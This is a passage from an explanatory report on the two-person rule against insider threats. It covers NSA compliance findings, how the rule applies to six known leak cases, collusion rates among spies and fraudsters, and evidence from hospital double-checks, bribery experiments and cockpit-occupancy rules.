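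The same finding recurred for years. Defense One's *The NSA Is Behind Schedule on Surveillance-Abuse Controls* (2019) describes it in the report for October 2018 to March 2019. It appears again in NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2020 to March 2021 and in the next two reports, which run to March 2022. In all three, the inspectors used the same sentence to report that two-person access controls "are not properly implemented for data centers and equipment rooms".

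This is good evidence that the NSA had not fixed the problem nine years after it announced the rule, but it is little help in judging how bad the problem was. The inspectors do not say how many rooms failed, or what "properly" means. Their wording would cover both a site with a broken lock and one that let people in alone every night. The repetition also doesn't prove that they kept finding new violations, because a recommendation stays on the list until the inspector general's office closes it.

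Some of the two-person findings were probably new rather than left over from 2017, judging by the age of the open recommendations. Of the 409 inspection recommendations outstanding in March 2022, according to NSA OIG, 273 were no more than a year old, 125 were between one and five years old, and 11 were older. They cover everything from fire safety to record keeping, so the ones on two-person access could be in any of the three groups. Still, two-thirds of the backlog was recent, and the inspectors introduced their list by saying that their teams "find many instances of noncompliance" with the rules protecting networks and data.

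In March 2018 the NSA had 699 open recommendations and had missed its own target date for 76% of them, Nextgov reported. Starting with the period that began in October 2020, Storch stopped requiring or tracking target dates and counted each recommendation as outstanding from the day his office issued it. He thought this would make the agency act faster, but it also means that later totals don't separate overdue work from work that is on schedule.

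NSA OIG's report for April to September 2021 summarized a review of 57 inspections of NSA field sites between August 2014 and December 2020. The inspections had found many problems at several sites, and some at all of them. The review covered information technology and security, among other subjects, but the public summary doesn't name two-person access as one of the repeated problems, and the inspectors did not examine every subject at every site. The finding on two-person access comes from the separate list of outstanding recommendations. These sources don't show that the NSA failed to implement the rule at 57 sites, or at any particular number of them.

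The pandemic also made rooms harder to inspect. From 2020, inspectors carried out several inspections remotely, through documents and interviews, and NSA OIG acknowledged that in-person visits can produce results that virtual ones may not. A remote inspector can read the procedure for entering a data center but cannot try the rack doors, as the auditors did in 2016.

Even so, inspectors kept noting similar problems at individual sites. At the NSA's office with U.S. European Command, they noted concerns about how staff managed the data center. In a virtual inspection of the office with the military commands responsible for defending North America, they found unsecured equipment racks and people from the host command acting as unofficial managers of the equipment rooms, according to the NSA OIG's report for April to September 2022. The unsecured racks are much the same failure as those in Texas,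 Utah and North Carolina six years earlier.

The inspectors don't explain why the agency struggled with two-person access. A staff shortage may have contributed, since they found too few people to perform two-person checks consistently in one of the NSA's surveillance targeting systems. A shortage doesn't explain the unlocked racks, because locking a cabinet takes very little staff time. Most likely, nobody at the site was responsible for the keys, which would fit the lack of guidance that the auditors found in 2016.

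### The other controls

The agency was also slow to control removable media. In the report for October 2020 to March 2021, inspectors warned that such media let a data transfer agent easily move data from one network to another, and said the NSA's plan to correct the problems needed further steps. Later in 2021, the NSA said it had combined technical and administrative controls and was still improving them. It first expected the inspectors to review these improvements by the end of December 2021, and later by the end of September 2022.

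Congress also ordered an audit of how well the NSA's security and counterintelligence staff protected it against insiders. The NSA's inspector general counted 22 activities aimed directly at the insider threat and five that helped counter it indirectly. The audit found increased risks in three areas, one of which was people bringing classified material in or taking it out. The details are classified, so the public cannot tell whether the auditors considered two-person access. ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022) notes that the agency's management agreed with all 469 recommendations the inspector general made in that half-year. The NSA had also agreed with all the recommendations in 2016, so its agreement is weak evidence that it will carry them out.

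Monitoring depends on logs, and another evaluation, by NSA OIG, raises doubts about the agency's. Eleven systems appeared not to have sent records to the NSA's central auditing system between March and June 2021. One of them, certified to hold data collected under foreign intelligence surveillance law, had sent nothing for about eighteen months, and about six months of its records no longer existed anywhere. This shows that a log can stop for more than a year before anyone corrects it, but not that administrators were going unwatched, because the central system mainly checks that analysts obey privacy rules.

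The NSA did better on controlling accounts. Inspectors rate its information security every year on a scale from 1 (ad hoc) to 5 (optimized). In their early 2021 report, managing identities and access was the agency's strongest area for the third year in a row. In 2022 that area, along with data protection and incident response, reached level 3, meaning the agency applied its policies consistently. No area reached level 4, at which an agency also measures whether its controls work. These ratings cover who can log in and what their accounts allow, so they would not change if an administrator with the right account worked alone.

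### What the public record shows after 2022

Later reports give less detail about individual problems. NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), which covers April to September 2025, lists open recommendations only by number, so readers without access to the underlying inspection reports cannot tell whether any concern two-person access. The agency may have fixed the problem at its data centers by then, or the finding may still be open. Compliance with the keyboard rule is even harder to track, because the inspectors had not publicly reported on it.

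## Would a second person have stopped the known leaks?

Six people account for the best-known losses of American classified material that have come to light since 2013. A second administrator would probably have stopped one of them, Joshua Schulte, and might have stopped Edward Snowden. The other four did not need an administrator's powers to take the material, so a rule for administrators would not have stopped them. A rule on printing and removable media could have stopped some of those four.

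The same three questions apply to each case: did the person act alone, did the act pass through a point where the employer could have required a second person, and would that second person have recognized it as wrong? Court records and official reviews mostly settle the first two, but the third requires a guess because nobody was there to watch.

### The two who used administrator access

Snowden worked alone, so the NSA's later two-person rule for accessing and moving data would have applied to him directly. But a partner might not have objected, because moving sensitive files was part of Snowden's job and the copying might have looked routine. The partner would have had a much better chance of noticing unauthorized copying with a list of the files Snowden was supposed to move that day.

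Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing a huge collection of the agency's tools and documents under the name Vault 7, and in 2022 a jury convicted Schulte of stealing it. Prosecutors said that in April 2016, after managers tried to take away his administrator privileges, he used access he had kept to return a server to an earlier state. He then copied backup files, put the server back as it had been, and deleted logs.

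Of the six cases, Schulte's best supports the rule. Rolling back a server and opening its backups are rare, distinct acts, so an employer can require approval for them without slowing down daily work. Schulte also had no ordinary reason to do either, and his colleagues knew he was in a dispute with management over his access. A second administrator would probably have asked what he was doing.

But the CIA would first have had to stop users from sharing administrator passwords, because with a shared password Schulte could have approved his own request. Its internal review of the theft found that users shared these passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable media. Logs would not have been a reliable backup either, because administrators can often alter them, as Route Fifty warned in 2013 and as prosecutors said Schulte did.

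### The four who took what they could already reach

Harold Martin worked for a series of government contractors, including at the NSA, and took classified material home for about twenty years. When the FBI searched his property in August 2016, agents found paper documents and about 50 terabytes of digital data in his house, shed and car. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defense information. Prosecutors did not show that he had given any of it to anyone.

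Nghia Pho, a developer in the NSA's hacking unit, took home paper and digital files between 2010 and March 2015. He told the court that he wanted to work in the evenings and get a better performance review.

Both men acted alone, and both had to get the material out of the building. The NSA could have required a second person whenever somebody copied files to removable media, but it is doubtful that this person would have noticed much. Pho was copying material that he used at work, so each request would have looked reasonable unless the approver also asked where the disk was going. Martin's collection was absurd as a whole, but he built it up over two decades, so an approver who saw one document would not have caught him unless someone was keeping count of the total.

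In May 2017, Reality Winner, a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia, printed a report on Russian hacking connected with the 2016 election, carried it out and mailed it to a news organization. According to the FBI's affidavit, the NSA's records showed that six people had printed the report, and of those six, only Winner had email contact with the news organization on her work computer. The print log helped investigators identify her within days, but the news organization already had the report.

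If the NSA had required approval for printing, a second person would have reviewed Winner's request. Her work concerned Iran, so an approver who asked why she needed a report on Russia would have had grounds to refuse. An approver who only checked that she was cleared to read it would have approved the request, as someone presumably would have for the other five people who printed the report.

Jack Teixeira is harder to classify. He was in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, "serving as an IT specialist", according to Good Morning America, a job that a rule for administrators would seem to cover. But he read intelligence reports on a classified network and wrote down or printed what he found, as an analyst might. He shared them with an online group on Discord, pleaded guilty in 2024, and received a fifteen-year sentence.

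The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* explains that the service's inspector general examined his unit separately from the criminal case. Night-shift members sometimes had maintenance tasks that left them "on their own for hours", according to the findings quoted by WBUR (2023). The unit had no permission controls on print jobs and no rules about what people could print. Task & Purpose adds that the unit confused access to a classified system with a need to know what was on it.

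Requiring two people on every night-shift task, or an approver for every print job, would have made printing much riskier for Teixeira. A colleague would also have had good reason to be suspicious, since maintaining a network does not require printing reports on the war in Ukraine.

Several members of his unit did notice his searches for intelligence, however, and reported less than they knew because they thought security officials might overreact. *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) lists this intentional silence among the primary causes. CBS News reports that the inspector general thought the leaks would probably have ended several months sooner if any of these colleagues had spoken up. According to Stars and Stripes (2023), the investigators did not find that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was disclosing anything. His colleagues had therefore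 failed to report suspicious reading rather than a known leak, but a second person is there to report suspicious reading too.

| Person | Alone? | Where the employer could have required a second person | Would that person have recognized it as wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden (NSA) | Yes | Accessing or moving files as an administrator | Uncertain, because moving files was his job |
| Schulte (CIA) | Yes | Rolling back the server, opening the backups | Probably |
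| Martin (NSA and other agencies) | Yes | Printing, copying to removable media | Probably not from any one document |
| Pho (NSA) | Yes | Printing, copying to removable media | Only if they asked where the files were going |
| Winner (NSA) | Yes | Printing | Only if they asked why she needed the report |
| Teixeira (Air National Guard) | Yes | Printing, night-shift tasks, but not reading or remembering | Probably, but colleagues who were suspicious kept quiet |

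All six acted alone, which supports the case for a two-person rule, but the third column weakens that case. The NSA announced its two-person rules in July 2013, yet Pho was still taking files home in 2015 and Winner printed her report in 2017. As far as the court records show, neither had to enter a server room or use an administrator's account, so even perfect compliance with those rules would probably not have stopped them.

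A rule broad enough to cover the readers would take a lot of staff time. An agency can require two people for the few commands that restore a backup, but thousands of employees print classified reports as a normal part of their work. If each of 10,000 employees prints five documents a day, approvers have 50,000 requests to consider, and they will soon approve most of them without thinking. It seems better to limit who can open which reports and require a second person only for unusually large or sensitive print jobs.

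### The limits of the test

All six of these people were caught, and most are famous because the material became public. Someone who quietly sells documents to a foreign government may never appear in a list like this. The CIA's reviewers wrote that if the Vault 7 thief had given the data to a foreign state and nobody had published it, the agency might still not know it was gone.

The test also assumes that each person's method would have stayed the same, which is unrealistic. According to the FBI's affidavit, Teixeira first typed out the contents of documents, then began taking documents home to photograph because he worried that someone at work would catch him transcribing. If the unit had controlled its printers, he might have gone back to transcribing. Schulte had already got around one attempt to restrict him, so he would presumably have tried to get around a second approver too.

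Memory is the only leak route that a second person cannot watch. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. Of the 62 who had no security clearance when they began, ten relied on their memory of classified information from earlier jobs. One of them, a retired Navy technician named Robert Hoffman, wrote up secret details of submarine operations from memory and left them on thumb drives for people he thought were Russian agents but who were from the FBI.

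Switching to another method often reduces how much a thief can take, though. Hoffman could remember facts about submarines, but nobody could memorize Snowden's documents or the CIA's backup files. A rule that forces a thief to rely on memory or handwriting may not prevent the leak of a single important fact, but it can prevent the loss of a whole archive. The yes-or-no answers in the table don't show this large benefit.

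### How often do spies work together?

A two-person rule works less well if insiders easily find partners. The best public evidence for espionage comes from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department created after the arrest of John Walker's ring. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, analyzed 150 people from PERSEREC's database and compared those who spied alone with those who had partners:

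| | Alone | In a pair | In a group of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 (57%) | 39 (26%) | 25 (17%) |
| Caught before passing anything | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Spied for five years or more, among those who passed information | 27% | 22% | 45% |

So 43% of these spies had at least one partner. This overstates how common conspiracies were, because the figures count people, and a ring of seven counts seven times. Herbig and Wiskoff also list the pairs and groups, so cases can be counted instead. The 39 people in pairs belonged to 27 pairs, since some partners were foreigners or never faced charges, and the 25 people in groups belonged to eight groups. Including the lone spies, that makes 121 cases, of which 71% involved one person, 22% a pair and 7% a larger group. The US counterintelligence history *Decade of the Spy* similarly reports that most of the new American spies in the 1980s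 operated alone, apart from the Walker ring and one other.

Even 29% overestimates how often two spies could have satisfied a two-person rule, because both would have to be authorized for the same material. A wife who only helps to sell documents, for example, couldn't serve as the second person at the safe. Herbig and Wiskoff name twelve pairs in which both members were in the database. In at least eight of them, one member appears on Herbig's later list of people who had no clearance when they began spying. At most four pairs could therefore have satisfied the rule, and their members might not have had access to the same material.

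James Harper and Ruby Schuler were a typical case of two people working together when only one had authorized access. Schuler, a secretary at a California defense contractor, let Harper, who had no clearance, into the office on evenings and weekends to copy Secret documents from her boss's safe. Requiring two authorized employees to open the safe would have stopped them unless they had recruited a second authorized employee.

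The other big ring of the 1980s would have been much harder to stop. Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant in West Germany, sold war plans to Hungarian intelligence, and after he retired he bought material from people who still had access. The database lists seven members of his ring. Several of them worked at the headquarters of the same Army division, so two of them on duty together could have signed for each other.

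The groups in the database also lasted longer, as the table shows, although there are only eight and the Conrad and Walker rings strongly affect that figure. If a two-person rule left mainly conspiracies, the remaining cases might be the hardest to find.

Secrecy biases all of these numbers. PERSEREC used public sources, so Herbig and Wiskoff could not count spies who were undetected or whose cases were still classified. The direction of the bias is unclear. Lone amateurs who telephone a foreign embassy are easy to catch, which would exaggerate their share. But conspiracies have more members who can make a mistake or confess, and one confession can expose the whole group, which would exaggerate theirs.

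### How often do fraudsters work together?

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases that its members have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 of them from 143 countries and territories, all investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. For about 2,050 cases it compares the loss with the number of people who took part:

| Perpetrators | Cases | Share | Median loss |
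|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,050 | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 373 | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 631 | 31% | $324,000 |

About half of these frauds therefore involved more than one person, compared with 29% of the espionage cases and about 10% of the crimes in the RAND database that Bunn and Sagan cited. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each collection counts. Many frauds need someone outside the company, such as a supplier who sends an inflated invoice and shares the proceeds. In the ACFE data, 48% of the accomplices were other employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. If roughly half of the collusive frauds involved a second employee, those frauds made up about a quarter of all the cases.

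Collusion also varied by region and industry, so a single worldwide rate is a poor guide to any one workplace. It occurred in 33% to 72% of cases depending on the region, and was least common in Western Europe and in the United States and Canada. In the technology industry, it occurred in 54% of cases.

The median fraud by three or more people cost almost six times as much as the median fraud by one person. ACFE suggests that this is partly because people who work together can get past controls that would stop one of them. That is plausible, but the figures can't distinguish it from two other explanations. Large frauds may need more people, and senior managers, who have access to more money, may find it easier to recruit subordinates.

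### Why neither figure fits a workplace with a two-person rule

Like the lone criminals in the RAND database, many of these spies and fraudsters probably acted alone only because they could. Suppose an organization without the rule would suffer 100 thefts over some long period, 90 by lone insiders and 10 by pairs. With the rule, suppose 80 of the 90 lone thieves give up, five find a partner and five find a way around it. The organization then suffers 20 thefts, 15 of them by pairs, so collusion rises from 10% of thefts to 75% even though the rule has prevented four-fifths of them.

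These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a high rate of collusion at such a workplace could mean that its rule works well. An organization considering the rule needs to know how often an insider who needs a partner can get one, but neither PERSEREC nor ACFE measures that.

A simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose an insider approaches colleagues one at a time until someone agrees or someone reports him. Each colleague agrees with probability a, reports him with probability r, and otherwise refuses and says nothing. The chance that he finds a partner before anyone reports him is

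a / (a + r).

Suppose an insider who needs an accomplice asks colleagues at random until one agrees or reports him. If 1% would agree and 50% would report him, he succeeds about 2% of the time. If only 5% would report him, he succeeds about 17% of the time, even though his colleagues are no more dishonest. A real insider would instead pick a friend or someone in debt, who is more likely to agree and probably less likely to report him. Of the 27 recruited spies since 1990 in Herbig's study, 11 came in through family or friends.

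The reporting rate is also the part an employer can most easily change. Herbig and Wiskoff found that co-workers' reports had led to the arrest of some spies, and that reluctance to report had let others continue. Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet because they expected security officials to overreact. People will probably report more often if they believe a report will lead to a conversation with their colleague rather than end his career, and that would make it riskier for an insider to look for a partner.

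## What do experiments and other professions show about a second checker?

Nobody was watching when the insiders in the best-known leaks took their files, so we can only guess how a second person would have reacted. Hospitals, airlines and laboratories offer more direct evidence, because researchers can observe two people working together and count what they miss. Much of that evidence concerns honest mistakes, though, and a check that catches mistakes may still fail against someone trying to deceive the checker.

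### Hospital double-checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug. The systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* defines a double-check as two nurses verifying the key details of the patient and the medication before either gives it. Both nurses want the patient to get the right dose, so studies of the practice test whether a second person catches errors, but not whether one prevents deliberate harm.

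An early comparison found that a second checker had a small benefit. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when one person checked and 2.12 when two did, a reduction of 29%, according to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, which summarizes the older research. Errors were rare even with one checker, so it took about 1,160 double-checks to prevent one. If each check took a minute of the second nurse's time, preventing one error would take about 19 hours of nursing. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

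Later research has not settled the question, and writers disagree about how to summarize it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* reports that a review by Koyama and colleagues found double-checking, as nurses carry it out, ineffective at reducing errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes what appears to be the same review as finding "insufficient evidence" that two checkers do better than one, which leaves open the possibility of a useful effect that nobody has measured properly. The second summary seems more accurate, because most of the studies reviewed either did not define an independent check or did not find out whether nurses had performed one.

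In the intensive care study's own data, staff double-checked 260 prescriptions, and patients missed doses on 11 of them (4.2%). The study attributes a 30% lower risk of missed doses to double-checking, which implies a rate of about 6% without it. The prescriptions that staff chose to double-check may have differed from the rest, so some of the reduction could have another cause.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian newborn units, shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In 30 units, a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug. In 35, a second person checked only high-alert drugs, the most dangerous ones if someone makes a mistake. The other 24 had no second check at this stage. Units that checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug.

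The results for units with no check weaken the case that more checking prevents errors. Those units had only 1.65 times the odds of the units that checked everything, and with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 5.36, the two groups may not have differed at all. If checking were the main thing keeping errors down, the units without it should have done worst. More likely, the units differed in other ways, such as how ill their patients were or how readily staff admitted mistakes.

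Hospitals also have alternatives that rely less on a colleague's attention. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which advises hospitals, ranks checklists and double-checks together fourth among seven kinds of measures for reducing errors. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* found the evidence for electronic medication systems convincing. Two Australian studies, each of several hospitals, reported modest but significant reductions in errors after such systems replaced paper.

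### Knowing the expected answer

Much of the uncertainty about double-checking arises because nurses use the term for very different things. Suppose a child weighs 18 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, or 270 mg. The first nurse misreads the weight as 28 kg and prepares 420 mg. In an *independent* check, a second nurse reads the chart, works out 270 mg without knowing the first answer, and then compares the two. In a *primed* check, the first nurse says "28 kilos, so 420 milligrams, right?" and the second nurse multiplies 28 by 15, gets 420, and agrees.

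The primed checker verified the arithmetic correctly but checked nothing else, and the error was in the weight. A person who has just heard an answer tends to look for signs that it is right, even when she has the information needed to spot an error.

The difference can be large. In an invented example, one dose in 100 is wrong. An independent checker who catches 90% of the wrong doses leaves one dose in 1,000 wrong, while a primed checker who catches only 20% leaves eight in 1,000. The hospital's records would show two signatures on every dose in both cases. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that in real records, too, a documented check was not necessarily independent or attentive.

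Simulations give a better idea than records of what the second person does. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes teams treating a simulated child in an emergency. Observers recorded 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that staff could still have caught at the double-check, but staff caught none. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step with the error but did not recognize it as wrong. In the other 15, they apparently did not check that step. Their checks most often left out how to give the drug, for instance as a single dose or a slow infusion.

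Catching none of the 29 errors is a poor result even allowing for chance. If the errors were independent and the checkers' underlying catch rate were above about 10%, the chance of missing all 29 would be less than 5%. The errors were probably not fully independent, because the same team could make several. A resuscitation is also about the worst setting for a careful check, so the result is weak evidence about checks on a quiet ward, or by an approver with an hour to consider a request.

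A more recent simulation suggests that double-checks can be incomplete even without an emergency. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians had to give an opioid safely in a room with planted errors and hazards. The typical participant detected or avoided six of the eight problems but performed only one of the seven items in the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other items. The professions did not differ significantly in how they performed the double-check.

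The participants were therefore fairly good at noticing problems on their own but poor at following the formal procedure. A hospital would have learned little about either by counting completed double-checks. The results also varied with the type of problem. While 95% drew up the correct volume, only 55% noticed that the drug was wrong or that the patient had a documented allergy. People expect to check the amount, and a wrong drug can be easier to overlook because every later step looks normal.

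Nurses have understandable reasons for skipping or rushing the second check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded rooms among the main barriers, and often no second nurse is free. Nurses are also less likely to perform a check if they think the drug isn't very dangerous. Researchers have also warned that double-checking can lead each nurse to rely on the other to be careful, which is the same shirking that Sagan described among guards.

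Software approvals have the same weakness. A log can record that an authorized colleague clicked "approve", but not whether she read the request or could tell a bad one from a good one. If the requester writes the summary she reads, she also sees the requester's answer before forming her own. To check independently, she would have to look up the task herself, decide what access it needs, and only then compare her answer with the request.

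### When both people trust the same instrument

Two people can also fail together because both rely on the same machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid indicates instead of looking for other information. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's instruction even though other instruments contradict it.

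In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second crew member reduces automation bias. They compared two-person crews with people working alone, and varied the instructions participants received. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation had not reported and to follow its incorrect directions. The bias persisted in crews in two parallel experiments, one with students and one with professional pilots.

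Two independent checks would do far better. If each person misses 20% of problems independently, the pair misses 4%. A crew misses as many problems as an individual only if the correlation between its members' misses is 1, meaning that whenever one misses a problem, so does the other. The real correlation evidently wasn't close to zero, though it may have been somewhat lower than 1, since an experiment of ordinary size can easily fail to detect a small benefit.

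Teaching crews and individuals about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A likely reason is that an automated instruction gives people something to verify, while nothing prompts them to look for a warning that never appeared. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent the bias. It found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals.

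These experiments study mistakes, but the result matters for malice too. If two approvers both depend on a tool that labels requests as normal, a thief who gets a request past the tool may face little resistance from either one. The second approver adds more protection if she uses a different source of information, for example by telephoning the manager who supposedly ordered the work.

### Partners who profit together

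Businesses call the two-person rule the *four-eyes principle*, and many use it against corruption. Siemens, for example, emphasized it in internal guidelines after a scandal over bribes it paid to win orders. Economists have tested the principle in bribery games, in which one player can offer another money for a favor that harms other people. These experiments test malice, though the stakes are small.

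In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) used a standard corruption game and found that requiring two people to decide together increased corrupt behavior. He analyzed the messages the players exchanged and found that arguments about their own profit dominated the discussions and crowded out arguments about other people's interests.

This result is surprising because a second person ought to act as a veto. Suppose that a share q of people would take the bribe if they were alone, and that pairs form at random. Both members are willing in q² of pairs, and the two disagree in 2q(1 − q). If the willing member gets their way in a fraction x of the disagreements, the share of pairs that take the bribe is

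q² + 2q(1 − q)x.

This is greater than q only if x is greater than one half, whatever the value of q. So pairs are more corrupt than individuals only if the corrupt member wins most of the arguments, or if being in a pair makes people more willing to take the bribe.

When each person has a real veto, any disagreement ends in refusal unless the willing person persuades the other. If 30% of people would take a bribe alone and nobody changes their mind, only 9% of pairs take it. Schikora's finding therefore means that the benefit of a second signature can disappear when the two people discuss a decision from which both would gain. An organization could have the second person decide before talking to the first, much as an independent checker calculates a drug dose before hearing a colleague's answer.

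The other experiments give mixed results. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested pairs who pay bribes instead of pairs who receive them. Using pairs made no difference when people played the game once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. That is somewhat encouraging for workplaces, where colleagues deal with each other many times, though repetition can also build the trust that a conspiracy needs.

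A student paper by Horten (2018), *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested the role of discussion more directly. She had each pair of potential bribe-takers face one potential briber, and let only some pairs communicate. Communication had no significant effect. This casts some doubt on the idea that conversation itself corrupts people, but it is one small piece of evidence.

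A much larger body of research examines people who can lie together for money. In one common task, a player rolls a die in private and reports the number. A second player sees the report, then does the same with another die. Both get paid only if the numbers match, and they earn more for higher numbers. Honest pairs should match one time in six. A pair that always reports two sixes is almost certainly lying, but the experimenter cannot prove that any single report was false.

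The arrangement makes cheating easier in several ways. The second player can get them paid on almost any roll by repeating the first player's number. She can tell herself that she is doing her partner a favor, since he would lose money if she were honest. If the first player keeps reporting sixes, he also signals that he doesn't mind cheating.

*Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of such research, covering 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in 21 kinds of task. People cheated together more when the financial rewards were high, when no third party suffered from it, and when they were in a laboratory rather than in the field. These comparisons show when joint cheating is more common, but not how often employees in a particular workplace would help a thief.

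In a popular account of the research, Leib describes dishonesty among partners as contagious and suggests that managers act on early signs. One of her proposals, zero tolerance for even small deceptions, could backfire in a workplace that depends on colleagues' reports. People in Jack Teixeira's unit kept quiet about him partly because they feared an overreaction. Her other proposal, to forgive whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing, seems more useful. It would have given the missile officers at Malmstrom who had accepted test answers a way to report the cheating without ending their careers.

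Most of these tasks reward both partners for the same lie, which makes collusion easier than it would be in many real crimes. Someone who helps to steal a secret must worry that the thief will keep the money, or confess and name her in return for a lighter sentence. Some researchers have begun to test games in which the partners can also cheat each other. But a partner can help a cheat without lying. Researchers call it *ethical free riding* when people stay honest themselves but accept the profits of a partner's dishonesty. An approver who suspects something but is more comfortable not asking would be doing much the same.

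### Two people in the cockpit

The longest public argument over whether a two-person rule is worth having is about airline cockpits. In Europe it started after a pilot deliberately crashed a plane, but the rule can also protect passengers when a pilot faints or falls ill.

The Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft on March 24, 2015. Two days later Carsten Spohr, the chief executive of Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, said he saw no reason to stop letting a pilot remain there alone. The next day, Lufthansa announced that it would follow the procedure US regulators already required, in which another qualified crew member locks the door and stays until the absent pilot returns (AIN, 2015).

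That same day the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members, including a qualified pilot, in the cockpit at all times. EASA called the recommendation temporary, pending the French investigation. It was never a European requirement, and airlines could use equivalent measures instead.

In early 2016 EASA asked people in aviation whether the measure worked. Its *Summary of survey results* (2016) covers nearly 3,800 responses from 56 countries, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the results, EASA also analyzed a weighted group of 268, made up of all the airlines, national authorities and trade associations that replied, plus small samples of individuals. In that group, 165 (62%) thought the measure was not effective and appropriate, 81 (30%) thought it was, and 22 had no opinion.

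Respondents said the rule could reduce security and introduce new safety risks. They also mentioned distraction in the cockpit and extra work and stress for cabin crew. When asked for alternatives, they most often proposed better medical and psychological examinations or support from fellow pilots. Some suggested putting a toilet inside the cockpit, which would remove the main reason a pilot is left alone.

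The survey was a poor test of whether the rule worked. It collected opinions, some from groups whose members would have to do the extra work, and EASA warned that the results might not be representative. It could not measure how many dangerous acts the rule had prevented, because such acts are too rare to count over a single year. Nevertheless, in July 2016 the agency replaced its recommendation with advice that airlines assess the risks themselves and decide whether to require a second person.

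German airlines dropped the rule the following spring. McCarthy (2017), in *Germany Erases Two-Person Cockpit Requirement*, gives June 1, 2017 as the effective date. According to *German airlines drop safety rule prompted by Germanwings crash*, the airlines' trade association argued that the rule brought no safety benefit and could even increase the danger, because crews opened the cockpit door more often and at more predictable moments, and more people had access to the cockpit. The association considered another crash like Germanwings extremely unlikely and thought criminals or terrorists were a much greater risk. *SWISS, Austrian and Lufthansa abolish two-persons-in-the-cockpit rule* (2017) reports that SWISS reached a similar conclusion in its own review, coordinated with the rest of the Lufthansa group.

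The association's argument was reasonable in form, because a rule meant to stop insiders can make an outsider's attack easier, and a larger group of authorized people contains more potential insider attackers. Whether it was correct depends on how often each kind of attack would happen and how much the rule would change that, and these reports give no figures for either.

The stand-in's competence was also a problem. OPSGROUP, a group of pilots and dispatchers, pointed out that the flight attendant's main task was to open the secure door for the absent pilot, and that attendants often learned how to do this in a five-minute exercise and then forgot.

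EASA reversed its position again on May 18, 2026. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) recommends at least two authorized people in the cockpit, including one pilot at the controls. It cites four events over the previous fifteen years in which one pilot was alone: an incident on a Transavia flight in 2012, the crash of a Mozambican airliner in 2013, the Germanwings crash in 2015, and an incident at Lufthansa in 2024. Experience in countries that require a second person, including the United States, China and Japan, persuaded EASA that the rule's risks were no greater than the risk of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit. EASA gives no accident rates, so readers cannot check how well that experience supports its judgment.

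The main reason for the rule has changed as well. The 2015 recommendation followed a deliberate crash, while the 2026 one is mainly meant to prevent a loss of control if the only pilot in the cockpit becomes incapacitated. An attendant can help much more with incapacitation than with a deliberate crash, because anyone can recognize a collapsed pilot and open the door. EASA now wants stand-ins to have over a year's experience with the airline, plus specific training that covers how to work the door and when to raise the alarm.

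The agency also answered some of the objections from 2017. It tells airlines to keep the cockpit door open as briefly as possible and to arrange the pilot's break in advance. It advises against using the most senior cabin crew as stand-ins, since passengers may need them in an emergency. The recommendation is still not mandatory, and national authorities may let an airline leave a pilot alone in the cockpit if the airline documents an equally safe alternative.

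A few months later, an attack took place in a cockpit that already had two pilots. On September 30, 2026, the co-pilot of a flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv allegedly stabbed the captain, according to ABC News' *In-flight attack on FlyDubai pilot puts aviation security measures under scrutiny* (2026). There were 182 people on board. *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026) reports that he used an axe in an alleged attempt to crash the plane, which fell 16,000 feet in 30 seconds. Passengers overpowered him, and the plane landed safely in Saudi Arabia. The airline said that off-duty crew secured the aircraft, according to Khaleej Times' *Flydubai Tel Aviv flight diversion* (2026). Investigators had not established a motive in the first days after the attack.

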